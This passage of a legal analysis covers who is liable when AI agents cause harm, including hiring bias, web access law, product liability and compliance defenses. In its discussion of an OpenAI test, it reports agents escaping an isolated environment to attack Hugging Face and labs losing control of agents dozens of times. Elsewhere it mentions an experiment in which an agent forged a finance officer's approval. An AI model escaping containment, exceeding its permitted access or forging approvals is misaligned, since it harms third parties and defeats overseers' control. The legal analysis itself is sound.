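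A legal agent acts under the principal's control, but employers can't inspect Workday's scoring rules. Chang argues in *Algorithm as Agent* that the right to control is enough, and that employers have it because they can switch features off, overrule a rejection or end the contract. This is persuasive, since a lawyer is a client's agent even though the client doesn't control the lawyer's professional judgment. Chang also sees strong evidence for the theory in its adoption by three independent drafters: Lin, California's civil rights regulator and Mobley's lawyers. That argument is much weaker, because the lawyers are paid to argue for the theory and the regulator finished its text after Lin's order. The regulation still matters in its own right, because since October 2025 California has treated as an employer's agent anyone who exercises "a function traditionally exercised by the employer"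 on its behalf, including through an automated system.

No court has yet decided whether Workday discriminated. In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed older applicants nationwide to sue as a group, and more than 15,000 have joined. Workday argued in January 2026 that the age discrimination statute doesn't let job applicants bring disparate-impact claims. Two federal appeals courts have held the same, according to HR Dive. Lin had dismissed a claim that Workday aided discrimination under California law, according to Labor and Employment Law Insights. But a later ruling lets other California claims proceed because the company has its headquarters there, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*.

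On November 10, 2026, Workday asked Lin to break up the age group and to refuse the much larger classes the plaintiffs want. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarizes the filings, in which Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". Workday says applicants described the same outcomes at 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and at nearly 500 that had not. If that is right, it weakens the plaintiffs' case on causation more than their theory of agency. Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027.

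The case matters most to the lender's vendor if the voice agent also decides who gets a loan. The federal rule against credit discrimination covers anyone who regularly takes part in credit decisions, so a vendor whose agent rejects applicants could be in Workday's position. The theory matters less for the sales calls, because a vendor that makes the calls is already directly liable as a caller.

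Chang would exclude a developer that publishes an open model, because an employer that downloads the model has not delegated anything to the developer. A developer that sells access to a model on its own servers is less clearly outside the theory, but it usually has no dealings with the employer or the lender, so it is hard to describe as their agent.

### Who acts when an agent visits a website?

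A federal appeals court recently sided with a vendor in a case under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Perplexity, an AI company, offers a browser whose assistant can log into a user's Amazon account and shop there. Amazon sued and won a preliminary injunction, a court order that applies while a case is pending. On August 4, 2026, the Ninth Circuit lifted the injunction, holding that the user had "accessed" Amazon's computers, with the assistant's help, and that Perplexity had not.

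Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) stresses that this depended heavily on the route the data took. The assistant's instructions passed through the user's computer, so Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's directly. The judges left open whether a company would be liable if its agent had more autonomy or connected directly, and whether Amazon could sue for breach of its terms of service. According to Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026), the law requires identifying the person who did the accessing, which is difficult.

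The lender's vendor could cite this decision to argue that the lender placed the calls. That argument is stronger if the agent runs on the lender's systems than if the vendor's servers dial the numbers. It is also stronger if the customer chose the specific task. Perplexity's users told the assistant what to buy, whereas Workday's customers allegedly left the choice of candidates to the software.

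### Helping a customer break the law

A vendor that is neither the caller nor the lender's agent may still be liable for assisting the violation. The people called probably cannot sue on this basis. The telephone statute doesn't mention assistance, and the Supreme Court held in *Central Bank of Denver* (1994) that private plaintiffs could not sue for aiding a securities violation when the statute didn't mention aiding.

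Regulators have more options. The FTC's telemarketing rule forbids giving a seller or telemarketer substantial help while knowing, or consciously avoiding knowing, that they are breaking the rule. Federal consumer finance law also covers reckless help with unfair, deceptive or abusive practices.

In both cases the vendor has to know something about the customer's conduct. Knowing that some lenders forget to connect their opt-out lists is probably not enough. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court refused to hold social media companies liable for helping the Islamic State carry out a terrorist attack, because they had treated the group much like any other user. But if a vendor's support engineer notices in the logs that this lender's agent is calling people who opted out, and the vendor keeps the service running, the FTC has a good case. A vendor that hosts the agent may well find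 out before the lender does.

The FTC has sometimes tried to hold a company liable for supplying the means to deceive, without relying on a specific customer's violation. Its 2024 complaint against Rytr concerned an option for generating product reviews in the company's AI writing service. A user could type a few words and receive a detailed review full of invented particulars, and some subscribers had generated tens of thousands. Rytr agreed to stop offering the option.

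Ferguson and one other commissioner dissented. In December 2025, with Ferguson as chair, the FTC set the order aside, concluding that the complaint had not established a violation and that the order burdened innovation. No court ruled on the theory, so a later commission could revive it. For now, it poses little risk to the vendor of an ordinary sales agent, but a vendor that advertised its agent as a way to reach people who had opted out would be taking a serious risk.

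### How much must a software maker know?

Criminal cases against programmers best show what prosecutors have to prove. In 2011 Navinder Sarao, a London futures trader who later pleaded guilty to spoofing, hired Jitesh Thakkar's company in Illinois to write a trading program. One of the program's functions moved Sarao's large orders to the back of the queue whenever someone else placed an order at the same price, so that his orders would rarely be filled.

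Prosecutors charged Thakkar with conspiracy and with aiding Sarao's spoofing. Sarao, their main witness at the 2019 trial, conceded that he and Thakkar had never agreed to commit a crime. The judge acquitted Thakkar of conspiracy, the jury could not agree on the aiding charges, and prosecutors dropped them. The function suited spoofing very well, but that was not enough for that jury to convict him.

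The same difficulty would arise if the lender's vendor had built a setting that turns off the opt-out check, because the setting has lawful uses, such as calls about a missed payment, which are not marketing. An email from the lender explaining why it wants the check turned off for a sales campaign would be much better evidence than the setting.

Roman Storm kept a closer connection to his software. He cofounded Tornado Cash, a service that pools cryptocurrency deposits so that outsiders can't trace who withdrew what. Its users included North Korean hackers. Mayer Brown's *The Tornado Cash Trial's Mixed Verdict* (2025) lists three conspiracy charges against him: conspiracy to launder money, to run an unlicensed money transmitting business and to violate sanctions. In August 2025 a jury convicted Storm on the money transmitting charge, which prosecutors had based on knowledge that the service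 was moving criminal proceeds. The jury did not reach a verdict on the other two charges.

The conviction carries up to five years in prison, according to the DeFi Education Fund, an advocacy group that supported Storm in court. The conviction may still be set aside. The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026) reports that a motion for acquittal is pending and that the judge has set the retrial on the other charges for April 26, 2027. Shortly after the verdict, Galeotti also said that writing code without ill intent is not a crime.

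Thakkar delivered a program and had little to do with its later use. Storm, according to prosecutors, kept running and profiting from a service after learning that criminals used it. Most vendors of AI agents stay involved with their product, as Storm allegedly did, since they host it, update it, charge a monthly fee and can often see what it does. This makes it harder for them to claim ignorance, even if the product is legitimate.

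### European rules on suppliers

EU competition law can punish a company for helping a cartel in a market where it sells nothing. AC-Treuhand, a Zurich consultancy, organized meetings for competing makers of heat stabilizers, a type of plastic additive, collected their sales figures, and offered to mediate in disputes. The European Commission fined it 348,000 euros. AC-Treuhand replied that it could not restrict competition in a product it didn't sell.

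The CJEU upheld the consultancy's fine in *AC-Treuhand v Commission* (2015). It held that a consultancy is liable if it intended to contribute to the cartel's aims and either knew what the members were doing or could reasonably have foreseen it and accepted the risk. Advocate General Nils Wahl had advised the Court to annul the fine, arguing that a consultancy puts no competitive pressure on manufacturers. Under the Court's approach, a vendor that pools its clients' interest rates to help them keep rates high is liable along with them, but selling the same agent to several lenders that each set their own rates does not make a vendor liable.

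Data protection law can apply to a supplier that in practice makes the customer's decision. In *SCHUFA Holding* (2023), a bank had refused a loan to someone with a poor score from SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau. When the applicant asked how the score had been calculated, SCHUFA gave only a general answer and said that the bank made the decision. The GDPR restricts decisions that software makes alone and that significantly affect a person. The CJEU held that calculating the score is itself such a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The court reasoned that otherwise the applicant could demand an explanation only from the bank, which didn't have one.

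This is close to Chang's test for Workday's recommendation tools, which depends on whether recruiters override them in practice. The SCHUFA ruling could apply to a vendor whose agent scores loan applicants with the vendor's own model. But SCHUFA scored people from its own database and was clearly a controller, so the ruling doesn't settle the position of a vendor that works only with the lender's data and on the lender's instructions.

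Such a vendor is a processor, and an authority can fine a processor for breaking its own duties. A processor must keep the data secure, follow the controller's instructions and warn the controller at once if it thinks an instruction is unlawful. In 2022 the French authority fined Dedalus Biologie, which sells software to medical laboratories, 1.5 million euros for failing to secure patient data and extracting more of it than its customers asked for. A vendor may therefore risk a fine if it sees an unfiltered customer list, realizes that the campaign is unlawful and doesn't warn the lender. A developer that never handles the lender's data has no comparable duties, because the GDPR only encourages software makers to take data protection into account.

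Germany's fines over diesel emissions show how an authority may divide the blame between a software supplier and its customer. Volkswagen sold cars with software that detected official emissions tests and fully cleaned the exhaust only during them. Bosch supplied the engine control units and their software. Prosecutors fined both companies for negligent supervision.

| Company | Punishment | Profit taken away | Total |
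|---|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen (2018) | 5 million euros | 995 million euros | 1 billion euros |
| Bosch (2019) | 2 million euros | 88 million euros | 90 million euros |

The prosecutors believed that carmakers' employees had taken the initiative in adding and designing the illegal functions, but that did not excuse Bosch, whose managers should have supervised the staff who built them. Volkswagen's total penalty was much larger than Bosch's, mainly because Volkswagen had earned far more from the violation. By the same logic, a vendor that helped a lender switch off an opt-out check would face a smaller fine than the lender, because the vendor would have earned a subscription fee rather than the profit on the loans. The German rule requires an offense that supervision should have prevented, so it fits a vendor whose engineers knowingly build an illegal function better than one whose agent misbehaves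 unexpectedly.

### Product liability

If a defective product injures someone, the injured person can usually sue its maker, even without a contract between them. US courts have long disagreed about whether software is a product for this purpose. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother bring product liability claims against Character Technologies, a chatbot company, over her son's suicide. The parties later settled. US product liability law generally doesn't compensate people for purely financial loss, so a lender couldn't use it to recover its $5 million from the vendor.

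The EU's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, expressly covers software, including AI systems. It applies to products put on the market after December 9, 2026. An agent launched before then remains under a 1985 directive that doesn't mention software. Under the new directive, the vendor is liable as the manufacturer of the agent, and the developer can be liable as the maker of a defective component. A lender that substantially changes the agent outside the vendor's control also counts as a manufacturer. The directive exempts free and open-source software only if its supplier is not acting commercially.

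A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect or as the law requires. A court must consider the effect of a product's ability to keep learning after release. The vendor is also liable for later defects caused by its updates, or by a failure to supply updates needed for safety, as long as the product is under its control.

The injured person must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. Someone who presents a plausible claim can ask the court to order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence, such as test results and logs, subject to protection for trade secrets. The court must then presume that the product was defective in any of these situations:

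- The vendor fails to disclose the evidence.
- The product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage.
- The damage came from an obvious malfunction during foreseeable use.

If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove a defect, causation or both, a court must also presume whichever the claimant shows is likely. This presumption could be the most helpful one for people harmed by AI agents, because few of them could explain why a model chose a particular action. The vendor can rebut all of these presumptions.

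The directive covers only some kinds of loss, and only people, not companies, can claim.

| Loss | Covered? |
|---|---|
| An agent running a home's heating causes a fire that injures the residents | Yes |
| An agent deletes a family's photos | Yes |
| A person develops a medically recognized illness after an agent's harassing calls | Yes, if the agent was defective |
| An agent deletes a company's customer database | No, because the data were for professional use |
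| A person finds an unwanted sales call annoying | No |
| An authority fines the lender under the GDPR | No, because the loss is purely financial and falls on a company |

The directive therefore leaves a regulatory fine with the company the authority chose to punish. Even if the vendor's product was plainly defective, the lender would need another basis, such as its contract with the vendor, to recover the money. This split makes some sense because compensation depends on what the victim lost, while a fine depends on which company had a duty to prevent the violation and how badly it behaved.

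A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive of 2022, would have covered other losses that national law recognizes, including some from discrimination. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and presume, under certain conditions, that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's output. It too concerned damages rather than fines. The Commission withdrew it in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement, so people with such claims depend on member states' differing laws.

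### When the developer runs the agent itself

OpenAI was both developer and deployer in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. It was testing its models' hacking skills in what should have been an isolated environment. About 700 agents escaped and attacked the platform for roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The agents were apparently trying to get the answers to the test. According to KQED, OpenAI had told the models to hack, but not to break into another company.

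That distinction is the main obstacle to a criminal case. People often compare the incident with the Morris worm, a program that Robert Morris released onto the early internet in 1988 and that did far more damage than he intended. An appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991 because the hacking statute required proof that he intended the unauthorized access, but not that he intended the damage. Morris had meant his program to enter strangers' computers, whereas OpenAI's staff meant their agents to attack computers inside the test. If nobody at OpenAI intended access to an outsider's system, the Morris case doesn't help prosecutors.

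The Perplexity decision doesn't help them much either. Its reasoning suggests that a person, not the software, accessed Hugging Face, and OpenAI is the obvious candidate. But this addresses only whose act it was. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* that no one had brought criminal charges by mid-October. Hugging Face could sue for damages under the same statute if it lost at least $5,000, but it would also have to prove intentional access.

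California avoided the problem by suing under laws that don't require intent to hack. On November 16, 2026, its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI for unfair competition and public nuisance. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that the company missed or ignored earlier signs that agents had escaped, and misled the public about its safeguards. OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 of those incidents.

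In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) quotes OpenAI's response that it takes the problem seriously, has strengthened its safeguards and seems to have been singled out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. The last point may hurt OpenAI in court, because the attack was easier to foresee if every lab knew that agents might behave like this. But the nuisance claim may require more than foreseeability. In a lead paint case, a California appeals court required proof that the manufacturers actually knew of the hazard when they promoted the paint for use in homes.

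The state wants $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. If the court treats each of the 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the penalty is $400,000. It could be far higher if the court counts misleading statements instead. In an earlier case under the same law, California courts counted Johnson & Johnson's deceptive communications about pelvic mesh implants separately and imposed a penalty of $302 million. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations and change how it tests its models, which may cost the company more than the penalty.

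The FTC's probe of the AI labs has also advanced. On October 14 the agency sent demands of more than 50 pages each to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had also broken into other organizations during tests, according to Curi (2026), in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*. The demands cover security incidents, safeguards and marketing materials. The marketing matters because the FTC can prove deception by comparing a company's promises with its practice, without proving intent. It usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive practice, so an order to change its conduct is more likely.

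The lender's vendor and developer could face similar claims about their own promises. If the vendor advertises that its agent "always respects opt-outs" when the vendor's own tests found that it doesn't, the FTC can pursue the vendor for deception without deciding who made the 10,000 calls.

### Several vendors' agents in one task

Responsibility is harder to trace when agents from different companies work together. For example, the lender's voice agent might ask a data company's agent to update old phone numbers. The data company's agent returns the numbers without the opt-out marks, and the lender's agent passes them to a third company's agent, which treats the list as already checked and places the calls. Each agent worked as its maker designed it to, and no human chose this combination.

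Srinivasan argues on the Berkeley Technology Law Journal's blog that existing law assumes a single agent with an identifiable developer. Product liability assumes that a manufacturer selects the parts in advance, but here software assembled the "product" during the task. Vicarious liability requires someone who authorized the act, and the lender may not know which other agents took part. Several companies can share liability for one harm, but a court needs evidence of what each contributed, and agents often leave no usable record of their messages to each other.

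Srinivasan also objects that California's ban on blaming the AI doesn't specify which of several companies loses that defense. This objection seems mistaken, since all of them lose it. But the companies can still blame one another, and without records a plaintiff may be unable to disprove any of their claims.

The California case *Summers v. Tice* (1948) offers a partial answer. Two hunters carelessly fired toward a companion, and one of them hit him in the eye. The companion could not prove which, so the court held each hunter responsible unless he could show that the other's shot had hit him. A court could treat careless vendors the same way, which would give each of them a reason to keep good logs. But the rule helps only if every defendant was careless, and possibly no one in the lender's chain was.

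Srinivasan proposes that regulators require a log of every handoff between agents, a verifiable identity that links each agent to its developer, and explicit rules for dividing liability. One option is to presume that the developer of the coordinating agent is mainly responsible unless it proves otherwise. This would give victims someone to sue, and that developer is often best able to restrict which other agents the coordinating agent may call. But the presumption would be unfair if the lender had connected the other agents itself.

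EU data protection law already covers part of the problem. A processor may not bring in another processor without the controller's written authorization, and it remains fully liable to the controller for what the other processor does. If the vendor's agent sends the lender's customer list to an unapproved company's agent for processing, the vendor has probably broken that rule, even if nobody at the vendor knew about the transfer and every later call was lawful.

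## Does a compliance program protect the company?

A company facing any of these claims will usually cite its compliance program, which is the rules, training, testing, monitoring and discipline it uses to prevent and detect violations. Depending on the law, a good program can be a full defense, persuade a prosecutor not to charge, reduce the penalty, or make no difference.

The lender's calls fall under several rules that treat a compliance program differently. A program does not reduce the basic $500 owed for each artificial-voice call, because that liability requires no fault. But the same telephone statute has separate rules on do-not-call requests, which give a company a full defense if it "established and implemented, with due care, reasonable practices and procedures" to prevent unlawful calls. The FTC's telemarketing rule has a similar defense, called a safe harbor, for a seller that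 has written procedures, trained staff, a current do-not-call list and monitoring, provided the call resulted from an error.

It is unclear whether "error" covers an agent that writes in its log that a customer has opted out and then calls anyway. The lender could argue that its system malfunctioned. The FTC could reply that a lender that missed 10,000 such calls was not monitoring anything, and the FTC would probably win. A tested block on such calls that failed for an hour would be much closer to the kind of error the safe harbor is meant to cover.

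### No defense to a federal crime

A criminal case would require worse facts than the example has so far. Suppose the voice agent tells customers that a loan with fees has none, and a sales manager hears this on the recordings but lets it continue because he wants the money. That could be wire fraud, and respondeat superior would make the lender guilty of it too. The company's precautions don't matter under that doctrine, so a compliance program is not a defense, just as the hotel company's orders to its purchasing agent were not.

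If no human knew about the lie, there is probably no crime, and the lender doesn't need a defense. Attorney General Todd Blanche confirmed this in a memorandum to federal prosecutors on December 3, 2026. Its first principle is that "Using SI does not change the elements of an offense" (quoted in Robinson (2026), *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did*). SI stands for "Super Intelligence", the term that a September 2026 executive order tells agencies to use in place of "artificial intelligence". Unexpected behavior by a system does not create criminal liability on its own, but delegating a task to the system doesn't protect anyone who took part with a guilty mind. If prosecutors find a company's controls deficient, that does not by itself prove the company's mental state, at least under most statutes.

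### What persuades prosecutors not to charge

A compliance program matters more once prosecutors have a case and are deciding how to resolve it. Since March 2026, a single Department of Justice policy has covered all corporate crime except criminal antitrust violations, which have their own leniency program. According to the department's *Voluntary Self Disclosure and Monitor Selection Policies*, prosecutors will decline to charge a company if it reported the crime voluntarily, cooperated fully and corrected the problem in time, and there were no aggravating circumstances. The company must still compensate victims and give up its profits from the crime.

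Having a program before the crime is not one of these conditions. It helps mainly by letting the company find the crime early enough to report it. Prosecutors do expect the company to analyze the root cause and put an effective program in place as part of the correction afterwards, as the law firm Paul, Weiss explains in *DOJ Releases First-Ever Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy*. The lender would also have to report to the Justice Department itself. Telling only the FTC or a state regulator generally doesn't count, though it may earn some credit for cooperation. If an employee reports the lie about fees internally, the lender has to tell the department as soon as reasonably practicable and within 120 days.

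A company that reports in good faith but misses one of the requirements for voluntary disclosure can normally expect a non-prosecution agreement and a fine 50% to 75% below the low end of the fine range. A company that reported properly but had an aggravating circumstance can expect the same, unless it had several such circumstances or an especially serious one. The department's web page describes this second tier as open to any company that cooperated and corrected the problem, but Paul, Weiss quotes narrower wording from the policy itself, so a lender that never reported anything should not count on the discount.

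Prosecutors judge a compliance program by asking whether the company designed it well, gave it enough resources and authority, and made it work in practice. The Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024) breaks these down into detailed questions, some of which have concerned AI since September 2024. Prosecutors ask whether the company assessed the risks of the technology it uses, whether it can check that an AI system is working as intended, and what standard of human decision-making it compares the system with. The last question could help a careful lender. If its human salespeople used to call 2% of the people who had opted out and the agent calls 0.1%, switching to the agent improved the program.

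Blanche's memorandum adds questions that fit agents more closely. Prosecutors should examine what the company permitted the agent to do, who was responsible for oversight, and whether the controls were a reasonable response to the risk. *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026) quotes the memorandum's warning that a company can't prove its program effective just by restricting the agent's permissions and telling it to obey the law. The toner experiment supports this, since telling the agent to obey the law was rarely enough when the employee was in a hurry. Prosecutors may still credit a program that failed to prevent the crime, especially if it detected the crime in time for the company to correct and report it.

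The memorandum also directs prosecutors to consider whether a company's records "permit a reliable account" of what people and the AI system did. It says they should examine the choice of zero data retention, under which the company that runs the model doesn't store prompts or outputs. Many businesses choose this to protect customers' privacy, and Robinson notes that nobody knows yet how prosecutors will treat a choice made for that reason. A lender could address most of the concern by keeping its own restricted copy of the log. The illustrative questions set a stricter test, which is whether independent staff could reconstruct an agent's actions across several systems and outside companies. Few chains of agents like the one that passed along phone numbers without opt-out marks would meet it.

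All of this is guidance for prosecutors. It creates no new legal duties, and a defendant can't enforce it in court. Still, the department's new AI task force may help prosecutors apply it more uniformly. Sidley's *DOJ Establishes Super Intelligence Task Force to Coordinate AI-Related Enforcement* reports that prosecutors will notify the task force, if it asks, before they seek charges or settle an AI case, which gives it some influence over the terms.

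### How much a program reduces a US fine

If a court convicts the lender, the federal Sentencing Guidelines specify how much its compliance program can reduce the fine. The guidelines are advisory. For most fraud offenses, the court first sets a base fine, which is usually the largest of a figure from a table, the company's gain and the loss it culpably caused. The court then calculates a culpability score, starting from 5 points, which determines the minimum and maximum multipliers for the base fine.

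With a score of 5, the multipliers are 1.0 and 2.0. An effective compliance program subtracts 3 points, and the resulting score of 2 lowers the multipliers to 0.4 and 0.8. If the lender's base fine is $10 million, the program reduces the range from $10–20 million to $4–8 million. The table compares this reduction with the credit for cooperating and for reporting the crime promptly.

| What earns the lender credit | Score | Multipliers | Fine range |
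|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | 1.0 to 2.0 | $10–20 million |
| Cooperation and acceptance of responsibility | 3 | 0.6 to 1.2 | $6–12 million |
| An effective program | 2 | 0.4 to 0.8 | $4–8 million |
| An effective program, cooperation and acceptance | 0 | 0.05 to 0.2 | $0.5–2 million |
| A prompt report, cooperation and acceptance, but no program | 0 | 0.05 to 0.2 | $0.5–2 million |

If a company cooperates, promptly reporting a violation counts as much in its favor as having a compliance program, but a company without a program may never discover a violation to report.

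Credit for a program is also hard to get. A company loses it by waiting unreasonably long to report the crime after learning of it. The company also normally loses the credit if a senior person took part in the crime, condoned it or was "willfully ignorant" of it. The guidelines count the head of a major unit, such as sales, as a senior person. The company can still get the credit despite a senior person's involvement if the compliance officers report directly to the board, the program found the crime before any outsider did, the company reported it promptly, and no compliance officer was involved. If the person involved was an ordinary sales manager, the court presumes the program was ineffective, but the company can try to prove otherwise.

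"Willfully ignorant" has a broader meaning here than in *Global-Tech*. It covers anyone who knew facts that would have led a reasonable person to investigate, but didn't investigate. If a head of sales received a dozen complaints about hidden fees and never listened to a recording, the lender could lose the credit for its compliance program even if the head of sales wasn't guilty of anything.

These bars probably matter more for companies that use agents. On a human sales team, the lie might have come from an employee too junior for the presumption to apply. When an agent talks to customers instead, the guilty person is more likely to be its supervisor, who is usually a manager.

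The Sentencing Commission reported in 2022 that only 11 of the 4,946 organizations sentenced since 1992 had received the reduction for an effective compliance program. A lender therefore has little reason to expect its program to save it money at sentencing. A good program may still help a company avoid conviction altogether, which these figures don't measure.

### When the controls are the duty

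Some rules require a company to have adequate controls, so the lack of them is itself the violation. The most useful example for AI agents is Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of US shares, though the software involved was much simpler. In the summer of 2012, a technician installed new code on only seven of the eight servers that sent out Knight's orders. On the morning of August 1, the eighth server started running a disused function that sent orders without registering that they had been filled. In about 45 minutes, while trying to fill 212 customer orders, Knight sent more than 4 million orders into the market and traded more than 397 million shares. It lost over $460 million.

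In October 2013 the SEC fined Knight $12 million under its market access rule, which requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to have controls reasonably designed to limit the risks. The SEC did not have to show that anyone at Knight meant to send the orders or knew that the server was faulty. It found that Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check the installation, and no control that would have stopped orders once the firm exceeded its limits. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

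Knight's systems had also sent staff 97 emails about the error before the market opened, but the emails were not designed as alerts and staff generally did not read them. The unread emails might have helped Knight under a statute that requires knowledge, but they counted against it under the market access rule, because a reasonable system would have made sure that someone who could act on the warning saw it. A trading firm that gives an AI agent direct access to an exchange is in the same position, regardless of what the agent "intended" or how unpredictable its orders are.

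For a bank, willfully failing to maintain an adequate anti-money-laundering program is a federal crime, to which TD Bank pleaded guilty in 2024 (Slabe, 2026, *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*). The duty comes from the Bank Secrecy Act, which Blanche's memorandum lists as an exception to its principle that deficient controls don't establish the elements of an offense. If the lender is a bank and lets an agent screen suspicious payments, it could be prosecuted for having an inadequate program, but prosecutors would still have to prove willfulness.

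### The Texas and Colorado defenses

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, gives companies a full defense if they find their own violations, but only against claims under that act. A defendant "may not be found liable" if it discovers a violation through "testing, including adversarial testing or red-team testing". The defense also covers violations discovered through feedback from other people or by following state agencies' guidelines. It covers violations discovered through an internal review only if the company substantially complies with the AI risk management framework for generative AI from the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) or with another recognized framework.

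As the statute is worded, testing is enough by itself, though commentators often write as if a company needed both testing and the NIST framework. The provision also doesn't expressly require the company to fix what it found, but the state attorney general must give companies 60 days to correct a violation before suing.

The defense is narrow because the statute mostly bans developing or deploying AI with the intent to do specific things, such as discriminate unlawfully or encourage people to harm themselves. A company that finds an unintended effect in a test has usually not broken the statute, and a company that intended a violation doesn't need a test to discover it. The defense therefore matters mainly when one employee intended the violation and another found it. It also has no effect on federal law, so it would not reduce the $5 million in the lender's case.

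The defense in Colorado's AI Act of 2024 did require both parts. A company had to discover and cure the violation through feedback, adversarial testing or internal review, and had to follow the NIST framework or a comparable standard. The act concerned discrimination in decisions such as lending, so the defense would have suited a vendor whose credit agent was found to reject one group too often. But legislators postponed the act and then replaced it in 2026 with a narrower law on automated decisions, which takes effect in January 2027. The new law drops both the defense and the general duty of care it belonged to. It does let a company cure some violations after a notice from the attorney general, even if the company has never done any testing.

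### Data protection and cartel fines in the EU

Under the GDPR, an authority has to prove intent or negligence to fine the lender, so a lender that tested its block and checked its logs may avoid the fine altogether. If the lender was negligent, Article 83 requires the authority to consider its technical and organizational measures, any steps it took to limit the harm, its cooperation, whether it reported the breach itself, and whether it follows an approved code of conduct. Article 83 does not assign a percentage to any of these factors. The AI Act's list of factors also includes precautions.

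Ordinary precautions do little to reduce a GDPR fine. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, explains in its guidelines on fines that the GDPR already requires companies to have appropriate measures. A company's degree of responsibility will therefore usually count against it or be neutral, and will reduce the fine only if the company went well beyond its obligations. A lender that connected its opt-out list to the agent did what the law requires. It would have a better claim to a reduction if it had also hired outsiders to try to make the agent contact people on the list.

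The European Commission is stricter still about cartels. It told companies in a 2012 brochure, *Compliance Matters*, that having a compliance program would not reduce their fines. In its view, the reward for a good program is that the company doesn't join a cartel. The CJEU accepted this approach in 2013, when it refused to lower the fine of Schindler, an elevator maker whose employees took part in a cartel despite its compliance program. So if the lender's agent agrees on interest rates with a competitor's agent, the lender can't reduce the Commission's fine by proving that it trained the agent not to. It could still get immunity by being the first to report the cartel.

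The Commission's reasoning is hard to reconcile with the fact that even an excellent program will miss some violations, but it spares the Commission from having to judge whether a program was genuine. Some member states take a different approach. Since 2021, German law has required the competition authority and courts to consider effective precautions that a company took before the violation, and the Italian authority can also reduce fines for programs. The same agreement between two agents could therefore lead to a smaller fine if a national authority took the case.

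### Italy and Spain: a full defense if someone cheated

Italy and Spain offer the clearest full defenses for crimes. Italy's Legislative Decree 231 of 2001 makes a company liable if someone commits a listed crime in its interest or for its benefit. If the offender was a senior manager, the company escapes liability by proving four things:

- Before the crime, it had adopted and effectively implemented a program suitable for preventing that kind of crime.
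- An independent body within the company supervised the program.
- The offender committed the crime by fraudulently evading the program.
- The supervisory body did not neglect its work.

If the offender was a subordinate, the company is liable only if poor management or supervision made the crime possible. An effective compliance program rules out that basis for liability, whether or not anyone evaded the program.

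Italy's highest criminal court explained fraudulent evasion in a case about Impregilo, a construction company. Impregilo's chairman and chief executive had changed figures prepared by the responsible staff and then issued misleading press releases. Lower courts accepted the company's compliance program as a defense. In a judgment published in 2014, the high court sent the case back, holding that evasion requires some deception and that breaking the program's rules is not enough. The company eventually won in a judgment published in 2022.

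This condition is hard to apply to an AI agent. Suppose an Italian lender's agent has to file a regulatory return that contains false figures, and it forges the chief financial officer's approval, as one agent did in the experiment by Lee and colleagues. Deceiving a financial supervisor is one of the listed crimes. The outcome depends on what the people at the lender knew.

If no human knew that the figures were false, no one committed the crime, and the lender needs no defense. The decree allows a court to hold a company liable without identifying the offender, but someone must still have committed the offense. If the finance director knew the figures were false and told the agent to forge the approval, he fraudulently evaded the program with the agent as his tool, and the lender can use the defense.

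The hard case is a director who knew that the figures were false and told the agent to file the return, but did not know that it would forge the approval. The forgery defeated the lender's control, but the agent committed it, and software has no fraudulent purpose. On a literal reading, the lender loses the defense because the director himself deceived nobody inside the company. A court might instead ask whether the control would have stopped a director who used no deception. That seems the better question, because the condition exists to separate programs that could be bypassed only by deception from programs that anyone could ignore. But the wording refers to how people committed the crime, and prosecutors will rely on it.

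In September 2025, Italy's parliament instructed the government to clarify when companies are liable for offenses involving AI, taking into account how much control the human actually had over the system.

Article 31 bis of Spain's Criminal Code, in its 2015 version, has almost the same four conditions for senior managers, including fraudulent evasion, and a similar distinction for subordinates. A company that can prove only some of the conditions may still get a lower penalty. Spain's list of crimes includes fraud on customers, so a Spanish lender could use the defense if a sales manager let the agent lie about fees. The article also requires companies to review their programs when their organization or activities change. Replacing a sales team with an agent is such a change, so a program written for human salespeople and never revised would probably not qualify.

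### Slabe's offense of failing to prevent AI harm

The compliance programs discussed so far matter only if somebody has committed a violation, and when an AI agent causes harm, often no person is guilty under criminal law. Slabe, a researcher at ERA Cambridge, proposes a new offense to fill this gap. Prosecutors would have to prove that an AI system caused harm above a threshold set by statute, and that the defendant had developed and deployed the system. Internal use would count as deployment, so the offense would cover incidents like the attack on Hugging Face. The company would avoid conviction if it proved it had taken reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence.

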